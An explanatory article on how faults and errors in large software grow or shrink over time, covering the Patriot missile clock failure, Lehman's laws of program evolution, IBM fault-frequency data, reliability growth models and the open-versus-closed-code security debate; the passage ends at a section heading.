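# Whether errors in complex software and AI systems accumulate or are reduced over time

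## What counts as an error, and what makes errors grow or shrink

Every large program contains errors, and so does every system that learns its behaviour from data. Whether these errors accumulate over time depends on where new ones come from, who finds the old ones, and what happens once they are found. Programmers remove errors by repairing faults, but they can also introduce new ones when they add code or make a repair incorrectly. Existing errors can also lead to more errors, as when a running program uses an earlier wrong value to compute further results, or a model learns from the mistakes in another model's output.

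One accident from the 1991 Gulf War contains most of the distinctions that the subject needs.

### The Patriot battery at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, an Iraqi Scud missile hit an army barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. A Patriot battery, which tracks targets by radar and fires interceptors at them, was on duty to protect the air base there but never fired at the Scud. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the US Congress's audit office, the GAO, traced the failure to how the battery's computer converted time.

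The computer counted the time since its last start in whole tenths of a second. To predict where a target would appear next, it had to turn that count into seconds, which means multiplying by 0.1. One tenth has no finite binary form, just as one third has no finite decimal form, and the computer's registers (its working stores for numbers) held only 24 bits. The computer scientist Skeel, in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, worked out that cutting the expansion off after 23 binary places gives 0.1 × (1 − 2⁻²⁰) instead of 0.1. Each tick therefore came out short by 0.1 × 2⁻²⁰ seconds, or roughly a ten-millionth of a second. One hundred hours contain 3.6 million ticks:

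3,600,000 × 0.1 × 2⁻²⁰ s = 360,000 ÷ 1,048,576 s ≈ 0.3433 s

The same calculation for eight hours gives 0.0275 seconds, and both results match the figures in GAO's table. At the 3,750 miles per hour that GAO gives for a Scud, the missile travels about 575 metres in a third of a second, so the radar was searching the wrong part of the sky. GAO's own figure for the displacement is 687 metres, which implies a somewhat faster target. Army officials said that the system lost a Scud once the search area had shifted by 50 per cent. Israeli data had shown a 20 per cent shift after eight hours, which means the shift would reach 50 per cent after about 20 hours of continuous running. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours.

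Skeel noticed a gap in this explanation. Tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses, not on the absolute reading of the clock. If both readings are 0.0001 per cent too low, their difference is too low by the same proportion, which is too little to cause a failure. Skeel found that when programmers adapted the twenty-year-old software to fast ballistic missiles, they added a more accurate conversion routine but did not call it at every one of the half-dozen places that needed it. The program then subtracted a truncated time from an accurate one, which left the whole accumulated error in the result. On his account, the truncated tenth had been close to harmless until this incomplete improvement. The mismatch explains why the tracking error grew with total running time, which truncation alone does not.

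A restart took 60 to 90 seconds and set the clock back to zero, which erased the accumulated error. The short constant and the missing calls were still in the program, so the error began to grow again at the same rate. Crews could have kept their batteries usable without a software fix by restarting them every few hours.

The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, a day too late. The Army's Patriot office had received the Israeli measurements on 11 February and released the software on 16 February. On 21 February, the office warned users about "very long run times" but didn't say how long that was, because officials presumed that nobody would leave a battery on for so many hours.

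### Fault, state error and failure

People would ordinarily call all of this "the error". Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues separated the parts in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), and their scheme has an equivalent for each term below.

- A **fault** is a defect in a program's code or design that can cause wrong behaviour. At Dhahran it was the truncated tenth together with the missing calls. A fault that an attacker can use to break a security rule is a vulnerability.
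- A **state error** is a wrong value in a running system's memory or output, which later steps may build on. At Dhahran it was a time that was off by a third of a second. (Avižienis and colleagues call this simply an "error".)
- A **failure** is an occasion on which the system visibly does the wrong thing, such as not engaging a Scud.

Faults, state errors and failures need not increase together. During those 100 hours the number of faults in the battery's software stayed the same while the state error grew at a constant rate, and the system became unable to track a Scud only after the state error had passed a threshold. A fault may cause no state error until some rare input activates it, and a state error may cause no failure because the program overwrites the bad value or never reads it. When a component does fail, the components that rely on it receive bad input and may pass the error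 on. This is one form of compounding, the process by which one error makes later errors more likely or larger.

Avižienis and colleagues use the term "software aging" for the slow build-up of state errors in a long run. Their examples include memory a program never frees, file locks it never releases, and round-off errors that add up. The term is slightly misleading, since the errors accumulate in the run and not in the program's code. The usual remedy is a preventive restart.

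### Four clocks

Time can be measured in at least four ways when tracking errors. The first is the number of steps in a single run. The Patriot's clock error grew with this number, as do the errors of any system that feeds its own output back into its next step. The second is calendar time, which suits the faults in a program under maintenance because people add, find and repair them from day to day. The third is the number of published versions. The fourth, used in machine learning, is the number of training generations, where each model learns at least partly from the output of the model before it.

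The shape of a growth curve can depend on how time is measured. In *A model of large program development*, Belady and Lehman (1976) followed OS/360, an IBM operating system, through more than twenty releases in about twelve years. Plotted by release, its size grew roughly linearly, by about 200 modules each time. Plotted by day, its growth slowed because the intervals between releases kept getting longer. A claim that errors "grow linearly" or "level off" is therefore hard to assess without knowing how time was measured.

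Applying a result from one timescale to another is also risky, because errors can grow with each step a system runs without growing from year to year. If a Patriot battery's crew had restarted it every twelve hours, its clock error would never have exceeded 0.041 seconds, however many years it served.

### A balance equation for faults

For the faults in a program, as opposed to the wrong values in one run of it, simple bookkeeping goes a long way. Call the number of faults in the program at a given moment N, counting those that nobody has found yet. This is the fault pool. During a year, new code brings in a further *a* faults. Programmers find and fix a share *r* of the pool, and each fix introduces *b* new faults on average. The fixes take out rN faults and put back brN, so

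yearly change in N = a − r(1 − b)N

If *b* is below 1 and *r* is above 0, N* = a ÷ (r(1 − b)) is the only level at which errors are added as fast as they are removed.

If a = 100, r = 0.2 and b = 0, that level is 500. A program that starts with 1,000 faults loses 200 and gains 100 in its first year, which leaves 900, and after the second year it has 820. A program that starts with 100 faults loses 20 and gains 100, so it has 180 after one year and 244 after two. Each program's distance from 500 shrinks by a fifth each year, and after ten years they have about 554 and 457 faults. Whether an observer would conclude that errors decline or accumulate depends on which program they watched, even though programmers introduce and remove faults at the same rates in both.

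| New faults a year (a) | Share fixed (r) | New faults per fix (b) | What happens to the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.2 | 0 | tends to 500 |
| 100 | 0.2 | 0.25 | tends to about 667 |
| 100 | 0.2 | 1 | grows by 100 every year |
| 100 | 0.2 | 1.5 | grows without limit, and faster each year |
| 0 | 0.2 | 0 | shrinks by a fifth every year |
| 0 | 0 | any | stays where it is |

Repair helps only while *b* is below 1, and above 1 it makes matters worse. A value somewhat above zero is probably normal. Belady and Lehman assumed that any change to a program can inject new errors, and IBM's repair records for its mainframe operating systems contain many such cases. The level also rises in proportion to *a*. In *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, the security researcher Anderson similarly expected real products to reach a rough equilibrium, where each cycle's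 new code offsets the reliability gained from the last cycle's fixes, and software that takes on new code faster is less dependable.

The equation's weak point is that it treats *a*, *r* and *b* as constant. Testers tend to find the faults that appear most often first, so the rest are harder to find and *r* should fall. N also counts a fault that crashes the program daily the same as one that appears once in a thousand years, so the number of faults can fall without a matching fall in the failure rate.

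Belady and Lehman had a further reason to doubt that the rates stay constant. Their model of faults is close to the balance equation. Each round of work removes some faults and creates others, and if each round removed a fixed share and created none, the number of faults would decline geometrically. But they also sorted faults by history, separating those in the original design from those created by a repair, or by the repair of a repair. The number of possible histories doubles with every round, even if the total number of faults stays the same. They took this as a sign of growing complexity, which makes each later change more difficult. In the balance equation, that would appear as a falling *r* and a rising *b*. Their argument was theoretical, though, and their OS/360 data were counts of modules, not faults.

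### Faults reported and faults present

Nobody can observe N directly. A project has only a list of reports, and its length depends on how many errors there are and how hard people look for them.

The number of faults found in a year can be a poor guide to the number in the program. The number found is rN, which at the steady level equals a ÷ (1 − b) and so doesn't depend on *r*. With a = 100 and b = 0, programmers find 100 faults a year whether the program contains 500 or 250. Suppose a team at the 500 level doubles its search effort, raising *r* from 0.2 to 0.4. Discoveries rise from 100 to 200 in the first year, then fall back towards 100 as the number of faults in the program falls to 250. On a chart of reported faults, the program would seem to get worse and then return to where it was, even though it had lost half its faults.

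Reporting habits distort the count further. Anderson mentions users who restart the machine after a crash and would not know how to report a bug. He also cites a finding that IBM fixed bugs in its mainframe operating systems the eighth time they were reported, so eight reports could represent one fault. A public release usually brings a burst of discoveries, because customers use a program in ways its testers did not think of. Belady and Lehman point out that testing cannot show that a program has no faults left.

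The Patriot fits this pattern. American commanders had portable data recorders but chose not to connect them because they worried the recorders might shut the system down. Israeli commanders used theirs, and a measurement from their batteries exposed the clock problem. The lack of comparable recordings from the American batteries was not evidence that those batteries were working correctly.

### Two meanings of "open" and "closed"

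Those recorders supplied outside correction, which is information from beyond a system (tests, users, an expert, fresh data) that reveals or removes its errors. A system that gets none during the period in question is an isolated system. Many writers would call it "closed", but that word can confuse readers because it also describes software whose source code the public cannot read.

Anderson calls a system open or closed according to how difficult it is to find and fix its vulnerabilities. The obstacle may be a technical lock or a law against reporting defects. In *Security in Open versus Closed Systems*, Anderson argued that, under certain assumptions, easier access in this sense helps attackers and defenders equally. Avižienis and colleagues instead call a system closed when nobody can practically remove its faults, as with the hardware of a deep space probe.

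Whether the public can read a program's source code is independent of whether the program receives outside correction. A commercial program with secret source code and monthly patches is closed code, but it receives plenty of outside correction. A program running on a probe that has lost radio contact is isolated, even if its code is open and anyone can download it. It is clearest to use "open code" and "closed code" only to describe access to the source, and "isolated" only to describe a lack of outside correction.

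### The comparison with entropy

By the second law of thermodynamics, the entropy, or disorder, of an isolated system does not fall. Belady and Lehman borrowed the word "entropy" for one of their laws of program evolution, under which the "unstructuredness" of a program increases with time unless someone works specifically to prevent this. Lehman (1979), in *On Understanding Laws, Evolution, and Conservation in the Large-Program Life Cycle*, called the law an analogue of the thermodynamic one and attributed it to the way managers set goals. They choose goals with visible benefits, such as features and delivery dates. Tidying the structure of the code has no visible benefit, so it is rarely a goal, and each change leaves the program a little worse.

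That cause also limits the comparison, because a gas spreads through a box on its own, while people make every change to a program. Lehman stressed that such changes do not happen spontaneously and that software has no process by which old parts wear out. While nobody changes a program, it neither gains nor loses faults, so *a* and *r* in the balance equation are both zero and N stays constant. The law of increasing disorder holds for programs that are being changed, because the changes cause the disorder.

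A running program is a closer match, since the Patriot's clock error did grow when left alone. But physics does not make such growth inevitable. A computer draws power from outside, so it is not isolated in the physicist's sense, and a program can overwrite bad values or check its results against a spare copy without new information from outside.

Even if nobody changes a program, it can perform worse when its task or operating conditions change. The Patriot's designers intended it for use in Europe, against aircraft flying at up to about twice the speed of sound, and for a few hours of operation at any one site. In Saudi Arabia it faced missiles flying at five times the speed of sound and stayed switched on for days.

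## IBM's mainframe operating systems: repairs that add faults, and faults that almost never show

IBM's programmers spent decades maintaining the operating systems of its mainframes, the large computers that a whole organisation shares. Their records provide evidence about two opposite views of maintenance. Belady and Lehman concluded from OS/360 that change makes a program steadily harder to repair, while engineers who model reliability usually assume that each repair improves the program.

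### How much of OS/360 each release touched

For each release, Belady and Lehman counted the system's modules, which are its separate units of code, and the modules that programmers had worked on since the release before. They left out the first release because no customers had yet reported faults in it, and another because it lay off the main line of development. That gave them 21 sets of figures. The share of modules handled rose along a curve:

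share handled = 0.14 + 0.0012 R²

where R is the release's place in the sequence. The curve gives 26 per cent at the tenth release and 67 per cent at the twenty-first. Taken with their straight-line fit for size, this means that programmers handled about 700 modules for the tenth release and 3,300 for the twenty-first, although the system gained only about 200 modules each time. They got through some 11 modules a day for most of the system's life, whatever happened to tools, methods and staffing, so later releases took longer. *Lehman and Belady*, a later summary of the work, describes the growth in affected modules as exponential. An exponential curve did fit the data as well, but Belady and Lehman chose the quadratic as the simpler of the two.

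They measured complexity by the share of modules each release touched, which they admitted was a poor measure. A release might touch two thirds of the modules because the code has become tangled, or because managers asked for more changes that year. The steady growth of 200 modules is some evidence against the second explanation but doesn't rule it out, since programmers can rework old features without adding modules.

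Belady and Lehman also found that releases on which people worked faster changed a larger share of the system. They thought that haste produced errors, which programmers had to repair within the same release, and that maintenance teams tended to remove a fault's symptoms and leave its cause. People who had worked on such projects told them the same. They could not confirm this from the statistics alone, because they had calculated both the pace and the share from the same counts.

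The system also seemed limited in how much it could grow at once. Three releases each added more than about 400 modules. The first needed an unplanned clean-up release, and the other two ran late and performed disappointingly. After one of the three, release 20, the system split into at least two. Belady and Lehman thought that making many changes before customers used any of them let interrelated faults build up, and that these were much harder to untangle later. If they were right, faults need to be corrected from outside often, before they build up.

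### The "unless" in Lehman's laws

Repairing a fault in a program can make the next repair harder because it changes the design, whereas replacing a worn part returns a machine to its earlier state. Lehman (1980) adds that manufacturers make major improvements to hardware by designing and building a new model, while programmers layer new capabilities over a program's existing structure without redesigning the whole.

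Belady and Lehman treated this as a budget problem. A team can spend its money on visible progress or on upkeep, such as documentation and learning how the system works. Neglecting upkeep adds work to everything else. In their computer simulations, managers neglected upkeep until progress slowed, paid for a clean-up, and then neglected upkeep again. Despite the clean-ups, complexity in the simulations rose over the long run.

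Another of their models shows how errors can begin to accumulate in a program that has stopped growing. Suppose a team has 10,000 working hours a year, needs 20 hours for each repair and makes one error in every 100 hours of work, while each module adds another 0.1 errors a year. At 4,000 modules there are 500 errors a year to repair, which takes all 10,000 hours and leaves no time to add anything. If managers then halve the staff, the team makes fewer errors, but 450 still appear each year and it can repair only 250, so the backlog grows by 200 a year. In this model, whether errors accumulate depends on the size of the program relative to the size of the team.

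Lehman later renamed the entropy law the law of increasing complexity and kept its exception for programs that people work to keep simple. In 1996 he added a law of declining quality, under which a program in real-world use will seem to get worse unless people rigorously maintain it and adapt it to changes in its surroundings. These exceptions make both laws hard to refute. If a program becomes simpler over the years, a defender can reply that somebody must have done the necessary work. A fair test needs a separate record of how much of that work the programmers did.

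Tests on open-source programs, whose full history anyone can inspect, have had mixed results. Godfrey and Tu (2000) found that the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, had grown at an increasing rate for several years, whereas OS/360's growth per day had slowed. Israeli and Feitelson (2010) followed the kernel through 810 versions over 14 years, and their data supported the laws on continuing growth. The average complexity of its functions fell, mainly because programmers added many small functions. This is weak evidence against increasing complexity, because the average can fall while the old and tangled parts of a program stay the same.

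### The opposite assumption: every repair helps

A reliability growth model is a formula for how the failure rate falls as programmers find and remove faults. One of the earliest came from Jelinski and Moranda in 1972. The National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015), a study of how the US military tests its systems, summarises it together with its main successors. A program starts with an unknown but fixed number of faults, N₀. Each fault adds the same amount, φ, to the failure rate. Every failure leads to a repair that removes one fault and adds none, so after i repairs the failure rate is

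φ(N₀ − i)

A program always gives the same result for the same inputs, so the randomness in the model must come from which inputs users or testers happen to supply.

If a program has 10 faults and each causes 0.02 failures per hour of testing, it fails 0.2 times an hour at first, or once every 5 hours on average. Each repair lowers the rate by 0.02. The mean time to failure is 10 hours after five repairs and 50 hours after nine, and after ten no faults remain. Testers need about 32 hours on average to find the first five faults and about 114 hours to find the other five, including 50 for the last one.

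Goel and Okumoto (1979) described the same process with a smooth curve. If A is the number of faults that testers would find in unlimited time, the number they can expect to have found by time t is

m(t) = A(1 − e^(−φt))

With A = 10 and φ = 0.02, that comes to 6.3 faults after 50 hours and 8.6 after 100. The failure rate falls exponentially, from 0.2 an hour at the start to 0.074 after 50 hours and 0.027 after 100.

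These results depend on several assumptions:

- Nobody adds new code during the period.
- Every remaining fault is equally likely to cause the next failure.
- Programmers repair each fault as soon as it causes a failure, and the repair always works.
- Finding one fault does not change the chance of finding another.
- Testers use the program in the same way, and equally hard, throughout.

Belady and Lehman had rejected most of the assumptions on this list. They expected programmers to add code and make imperfect repairs, and thought that some faults hide others, so programmers must repair one before testers can detect the next. But they had no measurements of how often individual faults caused failures. Another IBM study provided these measurements, which contradicted the assumption that faults are equally troublesome.

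### Adams's data: most faults almost never cause a failure

Edward Adams of IBM published the study in 1984. He had an unusual advantage in knowing how much customers had used the software. Jones (2020), in *What do we know about software reliability?*, explains that IBM had this information because it charged by machine usage, and that most collections of fault reports contain nothing comparable. Without usage data, nobody can tell whether a fault has few reports because it rarely occurs or because few people run the program.

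In *Engineering Software Under Statistical Quality-Control*, Cobb and Mills (1990) reprinted Adams's figures for nine major products. They sorted the faults by mean time to failure, which here means the average time one user would run the product before that fault caused a failure.

| Mean time to failure (years) | Share of faults (%) | Share of the failures a typical user meets (%) |
|---|---|---|
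| 5,000 | 33.4 | 0.8 |
| 1,580 | 28.2 | 2.1 |
| 500 | 18.7 | 4.4 |
| 158 | 10.6 | 7.9 |
| 50 | 5.2 | 12.3 |
| 15.8 | 2.5 | 18.7 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 23.7 |
| 1.58 | 0.4 | 30.0 |

The last column gives the relative number of failures, calculated by dividing each share of faults by its mean time to failure and rescaling the results to add up to 100.

A customer who ran one of these products for ten years had about one chance in 500 of meeting any given fault from the top row. IBM learned of such faults only because it had so many customers, since a thousand installations accumulate 5,000 years of use in five years. The rarest class held between 31 and 34 per cent of the faults in each of the nine products, which included an operating system and software for the programming language Cobol.

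A program with 1,000 faults in these proportions would fail about 8.4 times a year. Repairing the 14 faults that cause failures most often would reduce that to 3.9, while repairing the 616 that cause them least often would reduce it only to 8.2. If all 1,000 faults caused failures equally often, the 14 repairs would prevent 1.4 per cent of failures and the 616 repairs would prevent 61.6 per cent.

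The failure rate also falls differently over time. The next table compares two programs that start with 1,000 faults each and the same failure rate, assuming programmers correctly repair each fault the first time it causes a failure anywhere.

| Combined use so far (years) | Failures per year, equal faults | Failures per year, faults spread as in Adams's data |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.4 | 8.4 |
| 10 | 7.8 | 3.2 |
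| 100 | 3.6 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.002 | 0.2 |

When some faults cause failures more often than others, the program improves quickly at first, because the most troublesome faults show up early, and then very slowly. After 100 years of combined use, its failure rate has dropped by 88 per cent, yet it still contains 81 per cent of its original faults. This slow tail looks more like a failure rate that falls in inverse proportion to time, the rule behind Anderson's argument about open and closed code, than like an exponential curve, which has no such tail.

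Testing before release also cannot remove the faults that rarely cause failures. According to Ladkin (2005), even the best statistical testing, in which testers choose inputs in proportion to expected use, can find only faults that cause a failure at least once in 100,000 hours of operation, or about eleven years of continuous running. Only 1.4 per cent of the faults in Adams's data cause failures that often, although they account for more than half of the failures.

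Cobb and Mills still took this as an argument for usage-based testing. The usual alternative was coverage testing, in which testers try to exercise every path through the code and are as likely to find a fault that rarely causes failures as one that often does. They calculated that 61.6 per cent of the effort in coverage testing would go to faults that cause 2.9 per cent of failures, and that a fix prompted by usage-based testing lengthens the mean time to failure 21 times as much as one prompted by coverage testing.

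### When a fix does more harm than the fault

IBM's customers could install fixes in advance for faults that other customers had reported, or wait until a fault affected them. Adams called the first option preventive service. It costs money to prepare and install, and a fix may itself be faulty. Adams weighed the expense and this risk against the failures that each fix would prevent. He found that most of the benefit came from fixing a small number of frequent faults, which customers discovered early in a product's life. Once the code had been in use for some hundreds of months, a typical customer would do better to leave most newly found faults unfixed until they caused a problem.

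The spread of failure rates explains the advice. Removing a fault with a mean time to failure of 5,000 years spares a customer 0.0002 failures a year. The average fault in Adams's data causes about 0.0084. If a faulty fix introduces one new fault of average frequency, then installing fixes for the 5,000-year faults does harm on balance once more than about one fix in 42 is faulty. For the 1,580-year faults the threshold is about one in 13. (The reasoning does not carry over to vulnerabilities, because attackers search for rare faults on purpose.)

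How often fixes are faulty therefore matters, but the evidence is uneven. Cobb and Mills write that Adams traced every failure report to its origin and found that most failures came from an earlier attempt to fix something else. They give no percentage, and the claim helped their case for Cleanroom engineering, which replaces programmers' own debugging with written arguments that the code is correct. If the claim holds, and if faults from repairs cause failures about as often as other faults, each fix in those products introduced more than half a new fault on average. In the balance equation, that at least doubles the level at which the fault pool settles.

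Yin, Yuan and colleagues (2011) measured the rate more directly in *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?* by sampling fixes for faults found after release in Linux, FreeBSD, OpenSolaris and a commercial operating system. Between about 15 and 24 per cent of the fixes were incorrect and affected users. Among fixes for faults in the timing of parallel operations, 39 per cent were incorrect. Some incorrect fixes only leave the old fault in place, so these percentages overstate how often a repair adds a new one. The percentages are still well above one in 13, which suggests that Adams's advice would also hold for many rare faults in later operating systems.

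Two related explanations for faulty fixes recur in this literature. Cobb and Mills blamed local repairs, in which a programmer makes one module work by itself but breaks the design it shares with others. Yin and colleagues found that programmers who had never before touched the relevant files made 27 per cent of the incorrect fixes. Belady and Lehman had guessed in 1976 that communication was a major problem in large projects. If so, one would expect some programmers to repair code without knowing its design.

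Faulty fixes are also the main reason the National Research Council criticized reliability growth models. The Council wrote that reliability growth during development is "often not monotonic" because corrections introduce defects of their own, so the failure rate sometimes goes up. In the ten-fault example, the failure rate is 0.12 an hour after four repairs. If the fifth repair removes its fault but adds one that causes failures three times as often, the rate rises to 0.16 instead of falling to 0.10, and the team needs three more perfect repairs of ordinary faults to reach 0.10. A curve that can only fall cannot fit such a period. The Council concluded that one leading group of models, which includes Goel and Okumoto's, often gives managers poor guidance.

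The Council also objected that a program's reliability depends on how people use it, so no single curve over time could describe that reliability even if every repair were perfect. It saw more promise in forecasts based on measurable features of the code and its history, such as code churn, which is the number of lines that programmers add, change or delete.

### Forecasts within one test phase

Simple models have nevertheless made good forecasts where conditions stayed fairly constant. In *Software Reliability Growth Models*, Wood (1996) applied them at Tandem, which made computers for businesses that needed their systems to run without interruption. He used data from the final test period of several releases, when a group separate from the developers tested the software. Wood compared the models' estimates of how many serious defects would remain at shipment with the number customers found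 in the first year.

| Release | Predicted remaining defects | Defects found in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33 | 34 |
| 2 and 3 | 33 | 28 |
| 4 | 10 | 9 |

Wood tried nine models, and Goel and Okumoto's simple exponential model gave the most stable and accurate results. A likely reason is that a test phase comes close to meeting the model's assumptions. One group runs one version of the software for a limited time and finds mostly the frequent faults, whose rates differ less than those of all the faults in the software.

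Wood's forecasts were credible only when he measured testing effort in processor time, rather than calendar time or the number of tests. He also had to adjust the data or the method for each release, for instance by building a special two-stage model for releases 2 and 3, so the close match is less impressive than it would be if he had fixed one method beforehand. *Good enough reliability models* notes that a model fitted to test results helps predict customers' experience if the test inputs resemble the customers' own.

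Wood regarded the predicted number of remaining faults as an upper limit on the number of different failures customers could meet. Adams's data make that doubtful over a long service life. A fault that appears once in 5,000 years will almost never appear in a few months of testing, so it hardly affects the fitted curve, and it will rarely appear in the first year after release. The estimates that matched so well are better read as forecasts of the faults customers would soon find than as counts of the faults still in the code.

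## The argument that open and closed code become reliable at the same rate

Supporters of open code argue that when anyone can read a program, people find and repair its faults sooner. Opponents reply that attackers also find the faults sooner. In 2002, Anderson argued that under the usual assumptions of reliability modelling the two effects are equally large. In the long run, attackers would then need as much time to break into an open system as into a closed one.

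The argument depends on a formula derived in *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species, and the limits of software reliability* (Brady, Anderson and Ball, 1999) to explain why large programs improve so slowly under testing.

### Why the failure rate falls as k/t

Suppose that fault i causes εᵢ failures per hour, that testers choose inputs at random, and that programmers remove each fault for good the first time it causes a failure. The fault then has a chance of e^(−εᵢt) of surviving t hours of testing, and if it survives it still adds εᵢ to the failure rate. The expected failure rate after t hours is the sum over all the original faults:

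E(t) = Σ εᵢ e^(−εᵢt)

Each term falls exponentially, but the sum can fall much more slowly, depending on how many faults there are of each frequency. Suppose that (k/ε)dε faults have rates between ε and ε + dε, where k is a constant. Every tenfold range of rates then contains the same number of faults, about 2.3k. For example, as many faults have a mean time to failure between 10 and 100 hours as between 100 and 1,000. For this spread the sum becomes an integral in which ε cancels:

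E(t) = ∫ ε × (k/ε) × e^(−εt) dε = k ∫ e^(−εt) dε = k/t

The result holds while the testing time is much longer than the mean time to failure of the most frequent fault and much shorter than that of the rarest.

If k = 10, the mean time to failure is 10 hours after 100 hours of testing and 100 hours after 1,000 hours. Testers find about 23 faults in between, and finding the next 23 takes them another 9,000 hours.

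Progress is slow because removing one group of faults leaves a rarer group that still causes failures. At any point in testing, about 90 per cent of the remaining failures come from faults whose mean time to failure is between a tenth of the testing time so far and ten times that. Testers have already found the more frequent faults, and the rarer ones hardly ever cause failures. Ten times as much testing removes most of the current group, but the next group has just as many faults, each a tenth as frequent, so the failure rate falls only to a tenth. Goel and Okumoto's exponential model gives all faults the same rate, so no rarer group remains.

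Brady and colleagues also found an upper limit on the failure rate that applies to any spread. They derived it by analogy with thermodynamics, but it also follows from a simpler argument. Because the failure rate only falls, it cannot now be higher than its average so far, which is the number of faults found divided by the testing time t. Testers who have found 50 faults in 1,000 hours can therefore expect at most 0.05 failures an hour from now on.

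Their further claim that large programs stay close to k/t for most of their working life is less secure, because it holds only if the spread is close to k/ε. They cite Adams's data in support, but by their own reading the frequent faults in it thin out faster than k/ε allows. Bishop and Bloomfield, in *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*, argue for a different spread, in which the logarithms of the rates follow a bell curve. *Software Security Growth Modeling* gives some support for k/t. Ozment tried seven growth models on vulnerabilities in the operating system OpenBSD and got the best forecasts from a logarithmic one, whose failure rate also ends up falling as 1/t.

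### The worst case for a given number of faults

Three years before that report, in 1996, Bishop and Bloomfield, in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, had worked out how bad a program could still be after t hours of testing if nothing is known about the spread. A fault adds εe^(−εt) to the expected failure rate. A fault with a high rate has probably gone by then, and one with a low rate adds little even if it is still there. The most harmful rate is 1/t, at which the fault adds 1/(e·t), where e is about 2.718. A program that started with N faults therefore has a failure rate of at most

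N/(e·t)

With 100 faults and 1,000 hours of testing, the bound is 0.037 failures an hour, or a mean time to failure of at least about 27 hours. The failure rate is that high only if every fault has a mean time to failure of exactly 1,000 hours. If the same 100 faults were spread as k/ε over five orders of magnitude, k would be about 8.7 and the program's mean time to failure about 115 hours. Bishop and Bloomfield expected the bound to be too pessimistic by less than a factor of ten for most real software.

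An engineer with an estimate of N can calculate the bound before testing begins. The bound is still useful when some of its assumptions are false. If a repair introduces a new fault, the same limit applies to that fault, counted from the date of the repair, so its effect shrinks as testing continues. If a fault must cause d failures before it is repaired, the bound on the failure rate is d times as high. With IBM's eight reports per repair, the guaranteed 27 hours would fall to 3.4.

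Bishop and Bloomfield compared the bound with several sets of records. In an experiment on three versions of one program, which had 31 distinct faults between them, most times to failure were longer than the bound required. One was far shorter because of a faulty repair. Telephone exchanges in Brazil's Tropico-R series sometimes ran more than ten times as long between failures as the bound required, but results were worse when engineers installed exchanges at new sites. However, Bishop and Bloomfield based N on faults already found, adding 50% for the exchanges, so an engineer making a forecast before release would have had a less reliable estimate of N.

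### How the difficulty of searching cancels out

Suppose that hiding the source code makes every fault λ times harder to find. Anderson cites an estimate that λ is between 3 and 5 for mature systems. Testers and attackers then both find fault i at a rate of εᵢ/λ. With the k/ε spread, the rate at which an attacker finds vulnerabilities after t hours of testing is

∫ (ε/λ) × (k/ε) × e^(−εt/λ) dε = (k/λ) × (λ/t) = k/t

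With k = 10 and 1,000 hours of testing, an attacker needs 100 hours on average to find a vulnerability in an open program. If λ = 5, finding bugs takes five times as long without the source, so 1,000 hours of testing a closed program achieves as much as 200 hours with the source. An attacker who could read the source would then need 20 hours on average. An attacker without it needs five times as long, or 100 hours, the same as for the open program.

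The formulas in the body of Anderson's 2002 paper omit the weight εᵢ, though the appendix includes it. Without the weight, the sum gives the expected number of remaining faults instead of the failure rate.

Although the two programs in the example fail at the same rate, the closed one still contains k × ln 5, or about 16, faults that testers would have removed from the open one. Anderson saw this as a reason for a vendor to keep its code closed, since opening it would give its staff many more faults to fix and the program would end up no more reliable. The risk is that the source leaks, which would cut an attacker's average search from 100 hours to 20 until testers caught up. Hoepman and Jacobs (2007) mention such a case in *Increased security through open source*. Parts of the source of Microsoft's Windows NT became public, and someone published an attack based on it within days.

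The cancellation shares several assumptions with the simpler growth models: faults are independent, programmers repair each one at once and for good, and nobody adds new faults or new code. It also requires the following:

- The program has many faults, with rates spread roughly as k/ε.
- Testers and attackers both search at random, over the same range of inputs.
- Hiding the source slows testers and attackers by the same factor.

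The result changes little if a few repairs fail. If 15 per cent of repairs leave the fault in place, the failure rate becomes k/(0.85t), which is 18 per cent higher but still falls in inverse proportion to t. New code has a larger effect. Brady and colleagues used nearly the same equations for living species, in which mutations keep adding defects, and found that the failure rate levels off at a constant above zero. In a program, the constant would be the number of new faults that programmers add per hour of testing.

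### A million rare faults

Anderson's example of a system that favours attackers has a million faults, each with a mean time to failure of a billion hours. Together they cause one failure per thousand hours, so an attacker needs about 1,000 hours to find one. A defender who spends a million hours finds about 1,000 faults, so the chance that these include the one the attacker will use is about one in a thousand. Fixing them lengthens the attacker's average search from 1,000 hours to 1,001.

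Anderson used the example to show that attack is easier than defence, but it is also a case in which open and closed code are not equivalent. The next table gives the average time an attacker needs to find a vulnerability when λ = 5.

| Faults in the program | Hours of testing | Attacker's hours, open code | Attacker's hours, closed code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread as k/ε, with k = 10 | 1,000 | 100 | 100 |
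| 100, each with a mean time to failure of 1,000 hours | 10,000 | 220,000 | 370 |
| 1,000,000, each with a mean time to failure of a billion hours | 1,000,000 | 1,001 | 5,001 |

When there are a million rare faults, defenders remove almost none of them whether or not they can read the source, so hiding it barely hinders them but slows attackers fivefold. When there are 100 fairly frequent faults, testers with the source remove nearly all of them, while testers without it leave about 14.

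In general, whether secrecy makes code safer depends on how the failure rate multiplied by the testing time changes as testing continues. If this product stays constant, as it does under the k/t law, secrecy makes no difference. If it is rising, closed code is safer, and if it is falling, open code is safer. In Adams's data it was still rising after 1,000 years of combined use, so vulnerabilities with a similar spread would give closed code some advantage.

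There is some evidence that different people find the same vulnerabilities more often than they would in the million-fault example. In *Open Source and Security*, Laurie describes reviewing OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library that he helped maintain. He found several vulnerabilities and kept them to himself for at least a month while he looked for more. Meanwhile, somebody reported one of them as an ordinary bug, and a developer fixed another without noticing that it affected security. If there were as many vulnerabilities as in Anderson's example, and each was as rarely encountered, two people would almost never find the same one. Laurie's experience covers only one library, though, and the faults that several people find are likely to be the ones that are easier to find.

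### When secrecy slows one side more than the other

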